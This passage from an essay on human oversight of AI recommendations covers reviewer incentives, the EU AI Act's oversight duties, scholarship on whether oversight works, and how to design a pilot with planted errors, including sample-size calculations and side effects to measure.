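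Protected review time deals with that problem directly, because the employer pays for the minutes and doesn't count them against the reviewer's output. Several short sessions may work better than a whole afternoon. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, and then declined faster. Reading claims is slower and more varied than watching scans, so the best session length could be quite different. Protected time removes the penalty for checking but doesn't give a reviewer who would rather answer emails a reason to read the file, so the employer may need to combine it with sentinel items.

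### Why a duty of oversight doesn't make anyone look

A law can require a company to have someone oversee an AI system without giving that person a reason to check it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

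These duties can remove obstacles. Even a motivated recruiter can't correct the AI if she has no way to override it. But nothing in Article 14 requires that she be paid for reading an application or face consequences for a wrong rejection. A warning about automation bias won't help either if she skips the check to meet her quota. Fines under the Act fall on companies, so it is up to her company to give her a reason to check. "Support" could reasonably include paid time, though the Act doesn't specify how much.

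The EU has also given companies more time to prepare. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies may do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and sellers pass the blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

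Others who accept that overseers are unreliable have tried to improve oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux points out that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, and keeping overseers under review. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions.

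These replies show that oversight could work under better conditions, but they don't show that any particular agency has created those conditions. Green is right to ask for evidence before deployment. Sentinel items could supply some of it. An agency that claims its staff catch the AI's errors could plant 200 errors and publish how many the staff caught.

### Running a pilot

An employer can test a remedy on some of its reviewers before imposing it on everyone. Suppose reviewers currently accept 50% of wrong recommendations, and the employer hopes a bonus for caught errors will reduce this to 40%. It needs about 388 independent decisions on wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level.

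Decisions by the same person aren't independent, since someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. To allow for this, the employer multiplies the number of decisions by:

1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 2.8, so the employer needs about 1,086 decisions, or 109 people, in each group. Collecting more decisions from each person helps only a little. With 20 each, the employer would still need 94 people per group, and no number of extra decisions would bring that below 78.

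Only decisions on wrong recommendations count towards these totals. At a natural error rate of 1%, a reviewer would need to work through about 1,000 files to encounter ten errors. Planting errors in 5% of files reduces this to at most about 200.

Both groups should get the same test files and know that tests exist, but only one group should receive the bonus. If only the bonus group saw planted errors, the employer couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of seeing more errors. The employer should assign reviewers to the groups at random. If reviewers sit together and talk, randomly assigning whole teams is better, but it takes more people because colleagues tend to work alike.

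Someone who doesn't know which group each reviewer was in should also reread a random sample of ordinary files to find errors the reviewers missed. If the bonus group catches more planted errors but no more real ones, the bonus has only made reviewers better at spotting the tests.

| Side effect | What to record |
|---|---|
| Good advice refused | The share of right recommendations that reviewers reject, using test files on which the AI is right |
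| Slower work | Minutes per file and the size of the backlog |
| Gaming | The gap between planted and natural errors caught, and first decisions that are identical or take only seconds |
| Dislike | Reviewers' anonymous ratings, and how many ask to leave the pilot |

A remedy that leads people to accept less bad advice can lose its whole benefit if they also reject more good advice. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 files. If reviewers accept 40% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, five fewer errors get through. But if they also reject 3% of the right recommendations instead of 2%, they make nine or ten new errors. The employer would be worse off unless wrongly accepting a recommendation does at least about twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

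A pilot large enough to measure the main result can easily miss this. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 independent decisions in each group. The employer should work out the largest rise that the data can't rule out and consider whether it could accept that rise.

Many employers don't have 218 reviewers. With ten people in each group and ten decisions each, a pilot could reliably detect only a very large fall, from 50% to about 19%. A small employer could instead measure everyone before the change, introduce it to a randomly chosen half first, and bring in the others a few months later. Comparing each reviewer with her own earlier record removes some of the effect of differences between people. The delay also lets the employer see whether the first group keeps checking once the bonus is no longer new and the test files start to look familiar.
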